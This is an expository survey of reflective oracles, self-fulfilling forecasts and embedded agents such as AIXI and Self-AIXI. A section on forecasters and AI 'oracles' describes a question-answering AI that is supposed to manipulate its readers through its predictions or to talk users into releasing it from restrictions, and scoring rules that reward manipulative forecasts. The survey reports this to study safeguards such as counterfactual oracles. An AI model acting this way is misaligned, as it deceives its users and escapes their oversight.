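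This blocks the last step of Nachbar's proof. Every deterministic strategy in the set still has an "evil twin" that beats it, so none of them is a best reply to ζ in matching pennies. Nachbar could then exclude randomising best replies too, because purity would put a deterministic version of one in the set. Here those deterministic versions exist, but no program with access to O can carry them out. When the randomness comes from the oracle, a deterministic strategy is not simpler than a random one, because a program would have to recognise ties to remove the randomness.

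Foster and Young's theorem depends instead on the premise that a forecast almost never leaves a player with randomly altered payoffs exactly indifferent between actions.

With a shared oracle, however, the forecasts can depend on the payoffs. Suppose a program can calculate the added amounts, and A is indifferent only at a forecast of 0.498. A's strategy, with these payoffs written into it, is then one of the programs about which the oracle must answer consistently. The argument about matching pennies still works, with errors of at least 0.495 instead of 0.5, so from some round on A's forecast must be exactly 0.498. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can achieve this precision because many of the programs that contribute to the forecast sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle determines how to fill in their missing probability.

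They also note that the set of strategies is countable, so it cannot cover payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers. A number drawn from a continuous range is almost certainly one that no program with access to O can calculate. A player with such a payoff would in general have best replies outside the set, and the opponent's beliefs would no longer contain a grain of truth. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for these players. Avoiding it requires payoffs that a program can specify, which is a mild restriction if the players are themselves programs.

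### Players who do not know the game

The other convergence result, from 2016, concerns players who may not know the rules, the payoffs, or even that other players exist. The game can be one endless interaction rather than a series of repeated rounds. Each player's hypotheses are now complete worlds that respond to his actions, generated by programs with access to O. The game and the other players together form such a world, so each player still has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show that Bayesian players can nevertheless fail to reach an equilibrium.

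In their example, two players face each other in matching pennies without knowing it. A repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and B always shows heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds and B one third. A would do better by always showing heads, and B by showing the opposite of A's predictable next move. But each player has what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, a belief that any change to its routine will very probably lead to a payoff of zero forever.

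Suppose each player puts the chance of this disaster at 90 per cent, and counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Departing from the routine is then worth at most 0.1 per round on average, even if it would otherwise lead to winning every round. The routine is worth about 0.67 to A and 0.33 to B, so both keep to it. As long as they do, they see the same things in worlds with the disaster as in worlds without it, so neither ever collects evidence about it. Their forecasts of what actually happens become accurate, but their beliefs about what would happen after a departure don't change.

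This cannot happen when the players know the game. A player who knows the rules of matching pennies knows that showing the other side can lose him at most a few rounds' winnings, and he sees his opponent's moves whichever side he shows.

Thompson sampling gets players to explore. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt it to arbitrary worlds. Their player repeats three steps:

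1. Draw one world at random from the hypotheses, each with its current Bayesian probability.
2. Act for a while as if this world were certainly the true one, following the strategy that is optimal in it.
3. Update the probabilities on what has happened, and draw again.

The "while" in step 2 is the effective horizon, the time after which only a small share of the discounted future remains. If each round of delay multiplies payoffs by 0.9, less than 5 per cent remains after 29 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 44. The player lets this share shrink towards zero, so he waits longer and longer between draws. He has to persist because some plans pay off only after many steps, and a single exploratory move would reveal nothing about them.

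A player who believes that departing from the routine has a 90 per cent chance of leading to disaster will, in about one stretch out of ten, sample a world in which departing is safe. He then departs as if he were certain of that world. If no disaster follows, the hypotheses that predicted one lose their weight.

The proof that this works uses the same idea. Suppose that two worlds each keep a probability of 0.3 indefinitely. The player then follows the optimal strategy for each of them in about three stretches out of ten. If either strategy had different consequences in the two worlds, the results would eventually raise the probability of one of them. Since that does not happen, each strategy must have nearly the same consequences in both worlds. It therefore matters little which of them the player draws, even if only one of them is the true world.

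Leike, Lattimore and colleagues conclude that the player's expected shortfall, compared with someone who knows the world, tends to zero. Large shortfalls become less likely over time but may keep recurring, because the player can always draw a bad hypothesis again. They give no rate of decline and think one is probably impossible for such a large class of worlds.

The standard for optimality is the best anyone could do from the player's present position. If the disaster was real and the player has caused it, nothing he does now makes any difference, so his behaviour counts as optimal. Bounding the total loss requires assuming that the player can recover from mistakes. The result therefore does not show that the cautious Bayesian player is foolish, since he may do much better in a world with real traps.

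If every player in a game uses a strategy of this kind, their play converges to an equilibrium. Each player's world consists of the game and the other players, so for any epsilon above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is within epsilon of a best reply to the others tends to 1. Impatient players who end up in matching pennies will therefore also come to choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. Players may remain wrong about situations that never arise, so their equilibrium can include bad replies in those situations, unlike the equilibrium reached by players who know each other's strategies.

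This argument requires Thompson sampling itself to be a strategy in the set. Wyeth and colleagues found that it matters for Thompson sampling whether the weights of the hypotheses add up to 1, which Leike and colleagues had called unimportant in a footnote. If the weights fall short of 1, the player will sometimes fail to draw any world and get stuck. The ordinary Bayesian mixture could rely on the oracle to fill the gap, but Thompson sampling needs the weight of each hypothesis, and nobody has shown that separately completed weights would still add up to 1. The 2025 theorem therefore assumes that the weights add up to 1 from the start and that a program can calculate them. With the limit-computable oracle from 2016, the resulting strategies are limit-computable too.

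### One oracle for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and Fallenstein worked, announced in *New paper* (2016) that the framework made it possible to model agents that reach Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". The main objection to the framework is that the agents rely heavily on the oracle to reach these equilibria.

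There are many reflective oracles, and the convergence theorems assume that all players use the same one. Suppose that two players, A and B, know each other's programs and both win if their coins match. Both showing heads is an equilibrium, as is both showing tails, and each is consistent with some reflective oracle. If A uses an oracle that settles on heads and B uses one that settles on tails, they both lose even though they reason correctly. A shared oracle prevents this by selecting an equilibrium for every game in advance. A theory of how players come to agree would presumably include some process of negotiation or adjustment, which would probably need its own assumptions.

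Players who learn could recover from this mistake, because "always tails" is a computable strategy and so belongs to the set for every oracle. More complicated strategies might be missing from some of these sets. Wyeth and colleagues show that any strategy, even an incomputable one, is available under some reflective oracle, because an oracle can assign any output to a program that never halts. A player may therefore meet an opponent whose oracle permits strategies to which his own belief gives no weight. It is not known whether any incomputable strategy belongs to the set for every oracle.

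Real players would have to use approximations, which makes agreement harder still. When several tables of answers pass the tests in the search for a reflective oracle, the order of the search determines which table it keeps. Two players who search in different orders, or stop at different stages, will hold different answers, and the theorems do not cover such players.

It is also unclear whether reflective oracles help with anything except predicting other agents. The ability to cope with a world more complex than oneself should be useful in many settings besides games against equals. If the oracle helps only in games, then either it is the wrong model of that ability, or agents need special machinery just for dealing with each other. The second possibility seems less likely.

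Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical and concede that it is hard to justify. They suggest that something like a grain of truth may still be realistic for humans. People treat one another as roughly equal in computing power, and since that power is limited, any chain of "he thinks that I think" must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of where it stops. They add, more speculatively, that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share enough to behave as if they consulted the same oracle. This is plausible for simple conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, but a reflective oracle has to settle every tie in every possible game.

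Their best reply is that an agent that models itself can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own future actions and the world, so it does not have to coordinate with anyone. The world need not consult an oracle either. It only has to behave like one of the worlds in the class, which includes every computable world. For the same reason, a player can learn to predict any opponent with a computable strategy, even if the two do not share an oracle. But if a Bayesian player's beliefs cover all computable strategies, its own strategy is not in general computable, so two such players still need the same oracle to be sure of learning to predict each other.

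## Forecasts that make themselves true (1954 to the 2020s)

A shared reflective oracle determines which of several equilibria the players expect. A similar choice arises when a forecast is public, because people react to it. A newspaper can cause a bank run by predicting one, and a warning about an epidemic can prevent it.

### When a correct public forecast exists

Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) the event's probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites two 1954 papers on public forecasts for this view of correctness, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by the social scientist Herbert Simon.

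A correct forecast exists whenever f is continuous, that is, whenever its graph has no jumps. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the diagonal, the line where f(p) equals p, and ends on or below it. Without a jump, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. For events with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several dimensions. They add that only one forecast is correct if changing the forecast always changes the probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

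Suppose first that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.7 makes the probability 0.3, a forecast of 0.2 makes it 0.8, and only a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

If f jumps, there may be no correct forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 1/2. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, which is the rule of the contrarian world. If the policymakers instead tossed a coin to decide when the forecast was exactly 1/2, that forecast would be correct.

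There can also be several correct forecasts. Suppose three people vote on a proposal, and each independently votes yes with a probability equal to the published forecast. The proposal passes if at least two vote yes, so

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting this equal to p gives p = 0, 1/2 or 1. If the forecast is 0, nobody votes yes, and if it is 1, everybody does.

A correct forecast may have little to do with what would have happened without it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, gives an example in *Predicting perverse donors*. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead adds a pound to the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.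 In both cases, the accurate prediction would be the same if the original cheque were for a different amount, or if the donor subtracted or added a penny instead of a pound.

Armstrong concedes that real donors do not behave like this, and that most self-fulfilling predictions concern events that could easily have gone either way. He expects larger effects when a prediction suggests a new course of action. If a trusted system tells the owner of a profitable company that next year's profit will be zero, the owner may conclude that disaster is coming and close the company. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely a recognised market oracle's predictions are to be self-negating.

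### How a small difference can decide the outcome

A forecaster who does not know f might publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens while that forecast stands, and publish that frequency as the next forecast. With enough observations, each forecast p leads to the next forecast f(p). For the three voters, two fairly similar starting forecasts lead to very different results.

| Round | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
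|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Near 1/2, each round increases the distance from 1/2 by about half. A forecaster who starts at 0.501 is above 0.6 after twelve rounds, while one who starts at 0.499 is below 0.4. The first ends up correctly forecasting that the proposal always passes, and the second that it always fails. The fixed point at 1/2 is also correct, but forecasters who adjust in this way never reach it unless they start there.

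Whether the forecasts settle also depends on how the forecaster adjusts them. If f(p) = 1 − p, the same procedure alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. A forecaster who moves only halfway towards the observed frequency reaches 1/2 in a single round.

Performative prediction is the machine learning term for the study of models that influence the data they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues take the term from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and co-authors, who studied repeatedly retraining a model on the data that its last version produced. Applied to forecasts, this is the procedure in the table. Perdomo and his co-authors call a model "performatively stable" if retraining leaves it unchanged, which for a probability forecast means that it is a fixed point. The follow-up post *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* likewise concludes that the starting point and the details of the procedure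 determine which fixed point such training reaches.

### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Now suppose the forecaster is M, the Solomonoff predictor, and at each step the world outputs a 1 with probability f(p), where p is the probability M gives to a 1. M's forecasts are not computable, so there may be no program for this world, even if f is a simple formula. If there is none, the convergence theorem gives no guarantee.

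M may still do well. For f(p) = 1 − p, one can prove this by comparing M with a fair coin. M's expected log loss at each step is at least

−(1 − p) ln p − p ln(1 − p).

This is ln 2 when p is 1/2, and for any other p it exceeds ln 2 by at least 6(p − 1/2)². A fair-coin forecast, which always gives probability 1/2, loses exactly ln 2 per step. If that forecast has a 6-bit program, M's total loss is at most 6 ln 2 greater, by dominance. The expected sum of (p − 1/2)² over all future steps is therefore at most ln 2, about 0.69, so M's forecasts converge to the correct value. The comparison doesn't help with the three voters, because there M can have a lower loss than the fair-coin forecast while still being wrong about the probabilities.

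If the forecaster is the reflective predictor instead, the theorem applies to any f that a program can calculate from approximations to p. Such an f has no jumps, so it has a fixed point. By the theorem, the expected sum of (p − f(p))² over all steps is finite, so p − f(p) tends to 0. If f(p) = 1 − p, the forecast has to approach 1/2. For the three voters, the difference is

p − f(p) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

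which is close to 0 whenever p is close to 0, 1/2 or 1. The theorem does not determine which of these values the forecast approaches. It does not even imply that the forecast settles near one of them. If the predictor became certain that the sequence would continue 010101..., the world would produce exactly that, and every forecast would be correct.

One can see where the choice comes from by writing out the forecast at a single step. Suppose the predictor gives weight w to the hypothesis that three voters are reacting to it, and that the remaining hypotheses together predict a 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the oracle answers. The forecast then has to satisfy

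p = w(3p² − 2p³) + (1 − w) × 0.6.

The slope of f never exceeds 1.5, so this equation has exactly one solution for any w below 2/3. At w = 0.9 it has three, at about 0.07, 0.47 and 0.95. The data and the prior are the same for all three, so the oracle's answers alone determine which one is the predictor's probability of a 1. They can make this difference only once the predictor assigns a high enough probability to the truth, which is that the world reacts to it.

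### Does a predictor look for forecasts that come true?

Forecasts can reach a fixed point even if no one searched for one. In an early discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, contributors disagreed about whether a system built only to predict would start searching for fixed points. One described a machine that announces its predictions and later sees what happened. Its data eventually show that the announcements affect events, so it has to find predictions that remain true once people hear them. For instance, its list of people likely to commit murder tomorrow would depend on whether the police were going to read it.

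Another contributor at first thought that Solomonoff induction was immune because it is uncomputable and so cannot contain a model of itself, but added that a computable approximation might not be. A third thought it was immune because it does not try to minimise its errors.

The first reason depends on the hypothesis class, so it does not protect the reflective predictor, which has hypotheses about its own forecasts. The second applies to both predictors. M's forecast is its degree of belief, the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and calculating it does not involve comparing what would happen after a forecast of 0.2 with what would happen after one of 0.9. A system that selects its output to minimise loss may make that comparison. This argument shows only that M does not search for self-fulfilling forecasts, and its forecasts may still become self-fulfilling.

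The debate became livelier in October 2019, when Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a machine whose users act on its predictions. It has the highest reader score of the posts listed on LessWrong's page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*.

Some readers argued that such a machine would not single itself out. It might learn that a box in some office makes accurate predictions, but treat the box as one more object in the world. Similarly, a neuroscientist is not born with any special knowledge of her own brain. Others replied that training favours models whose predictions come true, so if the predictions influence the outcomes used in training, a model that finds fixed points has an advantage even if it has no notion of itself. They agreed that the advantage disappears if developers train the model only on data it could not have influenced and do not update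 it afterwards.

A rough description of the box may also be enough. A machine that knows only that the box's predictions always come true could work out which prediction would come true if the box made it, and announce that one. Similarly, a user who often asks what he will do next, and tends to follow the answer, becomes more predictable, which makes the next answer more accurate and easier to follow.

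Another reply to the story showed that a simple Bayesian learner can drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast even if it does not model its own influence. In each round, the learner announces A or B at random, using the probabilities it currently assigns to them. An announcement of A comes true 99 per cent of the time, and an announcement of B always comes true. The learner wrongly assumes that A and B have fixed probabilities that its announcements do not affect, and estimates these from past frequencies.

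If the learner announces B in a share b of the rounds, B happens in a share

b + 0.01(1 − b)

of them, which is larger than b unless b is already 1. The learner raises its estimate accordingly, announces B more often, and in the end announces almost nothing else. Every hypothesis that favours B gains support from the learner's own announcements.

The argument proves where the learner ends up, but not that it gets there in a reasonable time. For a learner that uses Laplace's rule, which weights all past rounds equally, the share of A after n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.01), so halving it requires a history 2^100 times as long. A learner that gradually forgets, so that its estimates reflect about the last 1,000 rounds, would halve the share about every 69,000 rounds.

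The drift also depends on B being slightly more self-fulfilling than A. If A also always happened after an announcement of A, neither outcome would have an advantage. The share of B would still settle, but at a random value, with probabilities given by the learner's prior. The reflective predictor behaves the same way if f(p) = p, meaning that an event has whatever probability the predictor announces. Every forecast is then correct from the first step. If the weights of the hypotheses add up to 1, the resulting sequence looks as if someone had drawn one hypothesis at random according to its prior weight and let it run forever.

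### Forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy

A forecaster may instead choose the forecast that gets the best score under a scoring rule, which assigns a score once the outcome is known. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with fixed beliefs gets the highest expected score only by reporting them. Log loss and quadratic loss both have this property. Quadratic loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring forecast is in general not a fixed point.

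Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.6 + p/4 after a forecast of p. The only correct forecast is 0.8. The expected quadratic loss is the squared error of the forecast, (p − f(p))², plus the unpredictability of the event, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.95 | 0.8375 | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
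| 1.00 | 0.8500 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The forecaster does best by announcing 0.95, more than 11 percentage points above the true probability. Exaggerating makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, but it also makes the event more likely and so easier to predict. In the same world, the reflective predictor's forecasts would converge to 0.8.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier forum version of the paper, explains this with a betting market. A trader who holds many shares that pay a dollar if a candidate wins wants the candidate to win. If buying more shares makes a victory more likely, she may buy some for more than their expected value, because doing so raises the value of the shares she already holds. The market price then no longer reflects her beliefs.

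The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Under log loss, the best forecast in the example is about 0.87 and the true probability about 0.82, an error of five points instead of eleven. But changing the rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any given smooth and strictly proper rule and a smooth f drawn at random from a broad class, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules make the error as small as one likes. These rules must weight accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which might mean paying an expert millions of dollars for forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents for forecasts near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even with such a limit.

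They also tried 1,000 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, in which the probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These are toy worlds, and the study does not measure how much influence real forecasts have.

When there are several fixed points, scoring rules also favour the extreme ones. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

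f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

and the correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected quadratic loss is 0.24 at 0.6, but only 0.09 at each of the other two. A forecaster restricted to correct forecasts would therefore be indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably collapse. A forecaster who may announce anything does best by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then 94.6 per cent and the expected loss only 0.054.

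The incentive disappears if the forecaster treats the probability of the event as given while choosing the forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast that is best by this standard equals the probability it brings about, so it is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues think that AI systems trained this way would be safer, because they would report their beliefs and not select among fixed points for any purpose. The result for the bank would still depend on where training began. Repeated retraining from a forecast of 0.55 leads to 0.1, while retraining from 0.65 leads to 0.9.

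Boeken and colleagues propose making the forecast conditional on how people respond to it. In their epidemic example, the forecaster gives one probability of an outbreak with social distancing and another without it. The correct probabilities are 0 and 1 respectively, and publishing them does not change them. This works if the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision about distancing, and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outbreak. If one knows only which variables can influence which, such a condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

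A correct conditional forecast may not get the best score. Suppose a manager chooses between two projects and picks the one with the higher forecast. The first project succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the manager picks the first project, and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If the forecaster lowers the first number to 0.2, the manager picks the second project, the expected loss falls to 0.1875, and nobody finds out that the first number was false. Boeken and colleagues adapt this example from work by Othman and Sandholm, and prove that no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct forecasts if the forecast can influence the decision in arbitrary ways.

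They offer two solutions. If the manager always picks the option that looks best according to the forecast, the first is to pay the forecaster according to how well that choice turns out, so that the forecaster no longer gains by misleading the manager. The other is to estimate the event's unpredictability from repeated outcomes and subtract it from the loss, which leaves only the squared error. In the example with f(p) = 0.6 + p/4, a forecast of 0.8 then has an expected loss of 0 and one of 0.95 has 0.0127, so honesty is best. This method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it cannot work for a single election or bank run. It also gives every fixed point the same score. A third solution, which Boeken and colleagues credit to Rubi Hudson (2025), is to have several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

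### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong had earlier proposed training a system on questions whose answers nobody reads. In AI safety, an "oracle" is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and is unrelated to reflective oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that such a system could word an answer so cleverly that its users would release it from all restrictions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows.

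1. The user asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it. Erasure is rare.
3. If the device erases the answer, no human ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the actual result and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the user read the answer.

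The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the value it expects if the answer is erased. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's answer became public, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the predicted amount. For a company that would earn 6 without a public prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and after publication the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-fulfilling prediction would have been 10.5. In training, the network's error fell to zero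 for erased answers but not for published ones.

The design therefore gives up accuracy about the actual world to get an answer that does not depend on its own effects. For some questions this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because they intend to prevent what the oracle describes. But drivers who consult a forecast of next week's traffic want to know how busy the road will be after everyone has heard the forecast.

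Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that may choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. Because the users read every answer, the oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely, as when a system picks the share that will rise most and investors then buy it.

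The counterfactual design has a problem when there is more than one oracle. If the first oracle's answer is erased and the user then asks a second oracle the same question and reads its reply, the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world that reacts to the second oracle's forecast, not a world without forecasts. To give the intended answer, the first oracle would have to predict what happens if both answers are erased. The same problem arises if several organisations run counterfactual oracles and erase answers at different times, because each oracle then learns from events that the others' published answers have influenced.

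## Agents whose own actions are part of what they predict (2019 to 2025)

A forecaster whose forecasts influence events is acting on the world. AIXI chooses its actions explicitly, but it does not predict them. Its hypotheses take actions as inputs, so it assigns a probability to what it will see if it turns left, but not to whether it will turn left.

Several researchers have tried to design agents that predict both their own actions and their environment. Such an agent needs a grain of truth about itself and about its opponents. Even then, it may predict its own behaviour correctly but have absurd beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently.

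### An agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player interacts with the game only by seeing the screen and pressing buttons. He can keep every possible game in his head, and he never has to worry about what the game might do to his brain. They call such agents "dualistic".

Robots and people are smaller than their surroundings and are made of the same materials, so the world can damage or alter them. It may also contain copies of them. If an exact copy of an agent in another room has had the same experiences, it will make the same choice, and it is unclear whether the agent should think of itself as controlling one body or two.

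Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms because it always assumes that it will carry out the rest of its plan once inside. An agent that predicted its own actions from experience could learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

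At least one supposed failure of this kind is unconvincing. Nate Soares described a box of prizes that destroys itself if it detects the heat of an agent thinking hard, and argued that AIXI cannot understand that its thinking produces heat. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI would learn this connection from experience, like any other regularity. He thinks the real difficulty begins when the heat changes the agent's actions.

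### What would happen if I did something else?

An agent has to compare the consequences of two actions to choose between them, which may be hard if it already knows which one it will take. A Bayesian agent calculates the expected reward of an action by averaging over the cases in which it takes that action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, those cases have a total probability of zero, and the calculation divides zero by zero.

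Demski and Garrabrant describe a proof-based program that makes the wrong choice for a similar reason. The program has access to its own code and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement that if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. If there were a proof of P, the program would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because the program would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P. Given enough time, the program therefore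 finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

A little uncertainty about its own actions lets an agent avoid the division by zero but may not give it sensible beliefs. Suppose an agent is confident that it always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do other harmful things too, so the agent expects going right to end badly. It therefore always goes left, even if the right path is better.

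One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it sees what other actions lead to. This works in many cases, but the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read his source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but a policy of stealing would cost him the job, so he could wrongly conclude from the random theft that the policy is safe.

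### Solomonoff induction over actions and observations

The obvious way to include the agent's actions is to write actions and observations as one sequence and apply Solomonoff induction to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

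Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, each with weight 1/2. Under the first, it turns left with probability 0.9 and always finds a coin there. Under the second, it turns left with probability 0.1 and never finds one. AIXI treats its action as an input that carries no information, so it gives a coin on the left a probability of 1/2. Joint AIXI treats turning left as evidence for the first hypothesis, which made that action nine times as likely, so after turning left it gives a coin a probability of 0.9.

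Joint AIXI makes the same inference about actions it is only considering, so it follows a form of evidential decision theory. That theory ranks actions by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that the action had been taken, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause.

The problem with joint AIXI is that its actions, like AIXI's, are in general not computable. There may therefore be no program in the mixture that generates the combined sequence of actions and observations, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. This does not prove that the agent predicts badly, because it mainly needs good forecasts of its observations, and these may follow a simple rule once the actions are given.

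Wyeth and Hutter test this in a simple world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Alternating the actions and rewards gives a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, a case Lattimore and colleagues studied in 2011. The 2011 result implies that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards do not converge to the truth.

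Because of these errors, the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's. The probability that joint AIXI gives to a whole run of correct rewards, given the actions, is the product of its forecasts at each step. If the forecast is 0.9 or less at infinitely many steps, the product is below 0.00003 after a hundred such steps and continues towards zero. AIXI's own mixture contains the rule "the reward equals the action", so it gives every such run at least that rule's fixed prior weight. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint one either, since the evidence in an agent's own actions should sometimes improve its forecasts.

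Normalisation recovers part of what AIXI can do. The normalised forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic world whose rule for observations is in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a similar result holds for worlds that involve chance, but the problem is open.

The negative result assumes that someone chooses the actions to make the predictor fail. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. In their test world, it has a reason not to, because choosing 1 earns the reward. If it always chose 1, the sequence would be 1111..., which M learns easily.

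They also describe a mixture that avoids the problem with dominance. It reduces each joint hypothesis to its rule for observations given actions before taking the average. Hypotheses then gain or lose weight only through their forecasts of observations, and the mixture dominates the other two. But in the coin example, turning left would no longer count as evidence for the first hypothesis. The agent could no longer learn about the world from its own behaviour, which was a main attraction of joint prediction.

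### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) separates predictions about the world from predictions about the agent. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture over possible worlds and another, ζ, over the strategies it might be following. It updates ζ on its own past actions, much as a player in a repeated game updates beliefs about an opponent.

To choose an action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of each option, assuming that its later actions will follow ζ's forecasts. It takes the best option, and ζ then learns from this choice. AIXI instead works out the best plan for the entire future at every step.

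The practical motivation for Self-AIXI came from game-playing systems such as MuZero, which search through possible moves and then train a network to predict the moves that the search selects. The trained network makes later searches easier. Self-AIXI takes this idea to its limit by replacing long-range planning with self-prediction. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

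Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as AIXI. As ζ gets better at predicting the agent, the agent's choices improve less and less on the actions ζ predicts. If changing a single action would never improve the result much, the whole strategy should be close to the best one.

The argument needs the class that ζ covers to include the agent's own strategy, and Catt and colleagues do not construct such a class. Adding a mixture to its own class is easy, because averaging the mixture with itself changes nothing, but adding the agent's strategy is harder. Self-AIXI's strategy depends on ζ, so adding it changes ζ, which changes the strategy, and the added strategy may no longer be the agent's own.

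Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle solves this problem. They let ζ cover all strategies that programs with access to one oracle can carry out. Such a program can select Self-AIXI's actions the same way it selected best replies in games, so Self-AIXI's strategy is in the class, provided the agent may randomise when actions tie. The hypotheses about the world can use the same oracle.

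The agent Wyeth calls self-reflective AIXI uses reflective Solomonoff induction to predict its actions and observations together. Like Self-AIXI, it plans only one step ahead. Its own strategy is a program with access to the reflective oracle, so whenever the world is in the hypothesis class, the combined sequence of actions and observations is too, and the agent's forecasts converge.

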